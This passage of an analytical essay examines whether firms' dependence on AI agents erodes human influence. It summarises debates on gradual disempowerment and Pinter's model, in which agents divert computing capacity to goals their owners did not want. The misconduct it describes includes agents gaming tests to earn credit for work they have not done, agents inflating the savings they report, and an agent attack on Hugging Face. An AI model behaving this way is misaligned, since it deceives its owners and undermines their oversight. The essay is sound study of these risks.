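Few firms followed eBay's example. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, studied advertising on Bing after eBay's results became public. Among firms that, like eBay, rarely faced competitors' ads in searches for their own names, only about 11% stopped buying ads on those searches, and firms did not start running more tests. Rao and Simonov suggest that marketing managers had little reason to look for evidence that they had wasted money. A firm may therefore keep paying for a system when dropping it would save money. The finance department may be better placed to run a switch-off test than the department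 that bought the software.

Firms also need to repeat these tests, because software improves and people lose practice, so a test from last year may understate the current cost of switching the system off. In METR's first study, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected to be faster, as Fortune reports. When some of the same developers took part in the later experiment, their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty included no effect.

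### A hypothetical retailer

The retailer with 200 stores has annual sales of €400 million, an operating profit of €12 million and reserves of €20 million. Based on the supplier's reports, its managers believe that the pricing agent adds €8 million a year after its licence fee. The switch-off test puts the figure at €3.2 million. Having people set the prices would cost €2 million a year, and the supplier would charge €1 million for ending the contract early.

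Withdrawal would leave a first-year profit of 12 – 8 – 2 – 1 = €1 million if the managers are right, or €5.8 million if the test is right. Neither figure includes changes in rivals' behaviour, which might cost another €4 million a year, or 1% of sales. The table adds this possible cost and repeats the calculation for a weaker retailer, identical except for its operating profit of €6 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of euros.

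| Operating profit now | Agent adds | Rivals' reaction costs | First year after withdrawal | Each later year | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.2 | 0 | 5.8 | 6.8 | – |
| 12 | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | – |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | –3 | –2 | 9.5 years |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0 | –0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| 6 | 3.2 | 4 | –4.2 | –3.2 | 5.9 years |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | –5 | –4 | 4.8 years |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | –9 | –8 | 2.4 years |

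These calculations ignore interest, tax and the cost of rebuilding a pricing department. If recruitment and training cost €2 million, the first-year profit calculated from the test's figure would fall from €5.8 million to €3.8 million, and profit in later years would not change.

The verdict depends mostly on operating profit. The two retailers have the same agent, staff costs and rivals. After paying the pricing staff, the stronger retailer can lose up to €10 million a year from the agent's absence and its rivals' reaction combined before it makes a lasting loss, while the weaker one can lose only €4 million. Premise 4, that the loss is larger than the firm can bear, is therefore much more likely to be true of the weaker retailer.

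The next step is to value the agent. The test is precise enough to show that the stronger retailer could withdraw it. Even if the agent is worth €6.0 million a year, the top of the test's range, and rivals' responses cost another €4 million, the retailer would lose €1 million in the first year and break even after that. Its owners might still object, since withdrawal would mean giving up €5.2 million a year on the test's central estimate, even if rivals do nothing.

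For the weaker retailer, the same test is inconclusive. If rivals do not react, the result ranges from a profit of €3.6 million in each later year to a loss of €2 million, so the retailer would need a longer test or more stores. If rivals' reaction costs it €4 million a year, it makes a lasting loss even at the most favourable end of the range. The answer therefore depends on rivals' reaction, the one input the test does not measure. To estimate it, the retailer could return every store in one region to human control for a year and see whether local competitors change their prices more there than elsewhere. If a rule made all its competitors switch off their systems too, most of the €4 million cost would disappear.

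The other inputs matter less. The exit fee affects only the first year. Reserves determine how long the retailer can keep making a loss, but they can't turn the loss into a profit. In the worst case in the table, doubling reserves to €40 million would let the retailer operate for 4.9 years instead of 2.4.

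## When dependence on AI costs people influence and when it does not

A firm can need its software to survive and still control its own business. Many shops would struggle if they stopped taking cards, and most factories would close if they gave up electricity, but a factory owner still decides what to make, whom to employ and when to close. If firms depended on AI in the same way, premise 4, that the loss from withdrawing is larger than the firm can bear, could be true of every firm without people losing any influence. Hendrycks and colleagues use the power grid as a warning, but the comparison gives at least as much reason for reassurance.

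*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Switching a system off is only one way to regain influence.

### How an AI agent differs from electricity

An AI agent may choose a firm's goals as well as how to meet them, whereas electricity has no effect on which suppliers a factory uses. Suppose the manufacturer tells its purchasing agent to cut costs by 3%. The agent could bargain harder, buy lower-grade steel or drop a local firm that has supplied the factory for 20 years. These options would lead to different businesses, and the owner has not chosen between them. The kitchen shop's pricing software leaves far less undecided, because the owner set both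 the rule and the minimum price.

Unlike a power station, an AI agent may also pursue aims that differ from its owner's. A purchasing agent rewarded in training for the savings it reported, for example, might favour suppliers that quote high and then offer large discounts.

People can also lose the knowledge they need to judge an agent's decisions. A factory owner notices a power cut at once, but would need experienced purchasing staff to tell whether an agent had chosen well among 500 suppliers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time AI systems bypass people, institutions become less able to exercise judgement. In its account, people keep their votes and formal authority but eventually lack the expertise to contest what the systems decide. The paper is about governments, but a firm that has laid off its purchasing staff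 could end up in a similar position.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models, notes that relying on AI is not harmful in itself. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Such teams could win business by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. A firm could therefore keep a person involved in every decision and still produce work that fits people's values less and less.

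### Two forecasts about control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier technology because it could replace people in nearly all mental work. Past machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, so employers still needed people. That need gives people influence. They can strike, boycott a company or refuse to work in an industry, but they mostly steer the economy unintentionally, by earning and spending wages. In the United States, wages and other pay make up around 60% of GDP, and consumer spending around 70%.

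Competition would push firms to delegate to AI. If AI took over most work, strikes would lose their force and people who lived on wages would have less to spend, so it would be harder for people to correct the results. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen while the economy grows and people stay well off, a condition they call relative disempowerment. An economy could therefore drift away from what people want even if each owner could still instruct an AI agent.

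In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by methods between full delegation and approving every decision. A firm can audit a system, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict its access and install automatic cut-offs. They agree that a firm that insists on approving each decision will either approve them all without thinking or lose to a less careful rival, but they see this as a weakness of one extreme form of oversight. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising AI's work, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

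Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make firms careless. It did so in the American mining, meatpacking and steamboat industries until regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety. They also cite self-driving cars, where Cruise was less cautious than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Their counterexample is social media, where TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to respond, partly because social harm is hard to attribute to an algorithm.

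Pricing resembles social media in this respect. A driver who pays 5 cents a litre too much for petrol can't tell whether software is the reason, so the station's reputation may not suffer. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI. If they are wrong, auditors may struggle to understand the decisions they are checking.

### Critics and replies

Tom Davidson makes a detailed case against the disempowerment argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He points out that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. An owner could compete by letting AI make as much money as possible without oversight, then spend the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages.

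Davidson accepts that this would concentrate power among a small number of people. But he guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of aligning AI, a future where everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI would be better than they are at getting them what they want. And if the problem is gradual, people will have time to understand it and respond.

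In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that people can nominally receive income but have little say over it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King no longer decides how to spend the money. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose power gradually, since Parliament fought Charles I and beheaded him. That is a good objection to the example, but not to Kulveit's point that formal authority can outlast real authority.

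Another reply to Davidson was that relying on property is risky. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing to live on. If human labour became worthless, everyone would be in the pensioner's position and would depend on the state to protect what they owned.

Kulveit answered some of these objections earlier, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). When he argues that people will lose economic power, critics reply that the state will redistribute income. When he argues that the state will need its citizens less, they reply that democratic culture will restrain it. Each reply is reasonable, he says, but the economy, the state and culture would all come to rely less on people at the same time. His argument shows only that the safeguards could fail together. Davidson asks why the three, which start out healthy,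 would not keep one another that way.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues on sociological grounds. He thinks people would organise against the changes and that this could slow, redirect or reverse them, whereas in the scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He does not expect the process to be peaceful, and warns that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself cause severe disruption.

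The boycott that led brokerages to suspend index arbitrage and the anger that ended Instacart's price tests both support Jedlička. The firms gave way because they needed their customers' money, not their labour. Such pressure could survive widespread automation if people still had money to spend, which Davidson expects and Kulveit doubts.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the argument he was criticising. In this version, hundreds of companies sell AI that mostly pursues its own aims, and anyone who wants to compete has to use it, even though it passes on less than 1% of the value to its owner. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. The owners' dependence on AI differs from a factory's dependence on electricity because the owners can neither change the AI's aims nor find a better AI.

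### Pinter's model

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) examines whether markets would restrain AI agents that use a firm's resources for their own ends. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

In the model, a firm's owner installs an amount A of computing capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses an amount a for the firm's work and diverts the rest, b, to a task the owner does not want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owner then hires workers. As in Aghion and Tirole's work, the owner keeps formal authority, but here she can't undo an allocation once the agent has carried it out. She knows the agent's aims but can't dictate how it uses the capacity.

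The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. It chooses b to maximise

m·Π(a) + ψ·log(1 + b/b₀),

where Π is profit, m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep, and ψ is the weight on the score. The constant b₀ determines how quickly the benefit of further diversion falls. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to its score as it would take from expected profit.

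Wage changes help limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. If agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human work, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return some capacity to it. With the figures in Pinter's first example, if every agent cut its useful work by 10%, the profit from one more unit of that work would rise by about 7% at unchanged wages and 9% once wages had fallen, so part of the agents' incentive to return capacity comes at workers' expense.

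The restraint weakens if diversion can cause a loss across the whole economy. Pinter's example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the model, more diversion makes such a loss more likely. The loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agents as the risk rises. They then divert more, which raises the risk again.

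Because of this feedback, the same economy can settle in very different states. In the first example, agents may divert about 3% of their capacity, with a 14% chance of a common loss, or they may divert about 87%, with a 99% chance of that loss. Either outcome can sustain itself if firms expect that level of diversion. The example is deliberately extreme, since it assumes the loss destroys 99% of output.

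Pinter also finds that firms may install too much AI, because each ignores how its own investment affects the shared risk. In one single-industry example, people would be best off with 14% less capacity than firms choose. No firm would gain by cutting its capacity alone, but a small cut by all of them would help. With two industries, the result can reverse, because more AI in one can make the other's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws the other industry's agents back to useful work. A charge on AI capacity can therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

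Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make it harder for agents to earn credit for work they have not done. If every firm spends more on checks, useful production and wages rise, which offsets part of the benefit. In the model, moving a little money from AI capacity to checks works better because it reduces diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

To estimate roughly how large the problem is, Pinter collected 12 sets of estimates from four language models. The central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the chance of a common loss over a year is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that there is no second, worse outcome. In two of the 36 additional scenarios, the chance of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. These are language models' guesses about a hypothetical software industry, so they are weak evidence about real firms.

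The model can't show what a firm would lose by withdrawing, because its firms can't produce anything without AI. They also can't switch to another supplier's agent, though Pinter suggests that switching might restrain diversion further. The feedback from risk arises only because the common loss reduces the agent's score less than it reduces profits.

### Four tests

To tell whether dependence on AI reduces people's influence in a market, it helps to ask what they could still change if no firm could afford to stop using AI on its own.

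1. Can owners change the agent's goals without removing it?
2. Can they replace it with another system or with people?
3. Can the law change what it does?
4. Could all the firms withdraw together?

Electricity fails only the last test. If a case fails all four, as Davidson's worst case might, people have lost their influence over those decisions. If it passes any of them, they still have a way to regain that influence, provided somebody knows enough to see when a change is needed.

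| Test | Electricity | Share trading | Petrol pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goals | Yes, users choose them | Yes, within limits that rivals' speed imposes | Yes |
| Replace it | Yes, with another supplier | Yes, but market makers need equally fast software | Yes, with a manager |
| Change it by law | Yes | Yes | Yes, though prices may not fall |
| Withdraw together | No | Slowing down is feasible, but manual trading would be costly | Yes |

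In share trading, how much influence people keep depends on the firm. A pension fund's trustees choose which shares to sell, set limits for the broker's software and can move to another broker. A market maker can tell its software to take less risk, but can't afford to slow it down while rivals stay fast. Regulators can still enforce rules on the market maker, because exchanges record every order and firms are already required to have controls that stop their software. Regulators could also slow every firm at once by requiring batch auctions.

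Dependence on today's trading software is therefore mostly like dependence on electricity. The main weakness is a lack of knowledge within firms, as the Financial Conduct Authority's review of trading firms showed. Completed trades are also hard to undo, like the allocations in Pinter's model. If firms replaced narrow trading programs with AI agents that devised their own strategies, owners would be less sure what goals the agents were pursuing.

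Petrol stations have more freedom. An owner can cap the software's margin or give pricing back to the manager, and a station with moderate costs would survive the loss. German stations once managed without the software, so they could probably give it up together. The noon rule shows that the law can change how often the software raises prices.

Drivers have more reason to complain than station owners do, because the owners wanted the higher margins. Pinter cites Korinek and Balwit's distinction between AI that serves its operator and AI that serves society, and pricing software can serve its operator without serving society. Drivers can't change the software's goals or replace it, and in a town where every station uses it they may have no cheaper station to go to. They have to rely on the law, but the noon rule may have made things worse for them.
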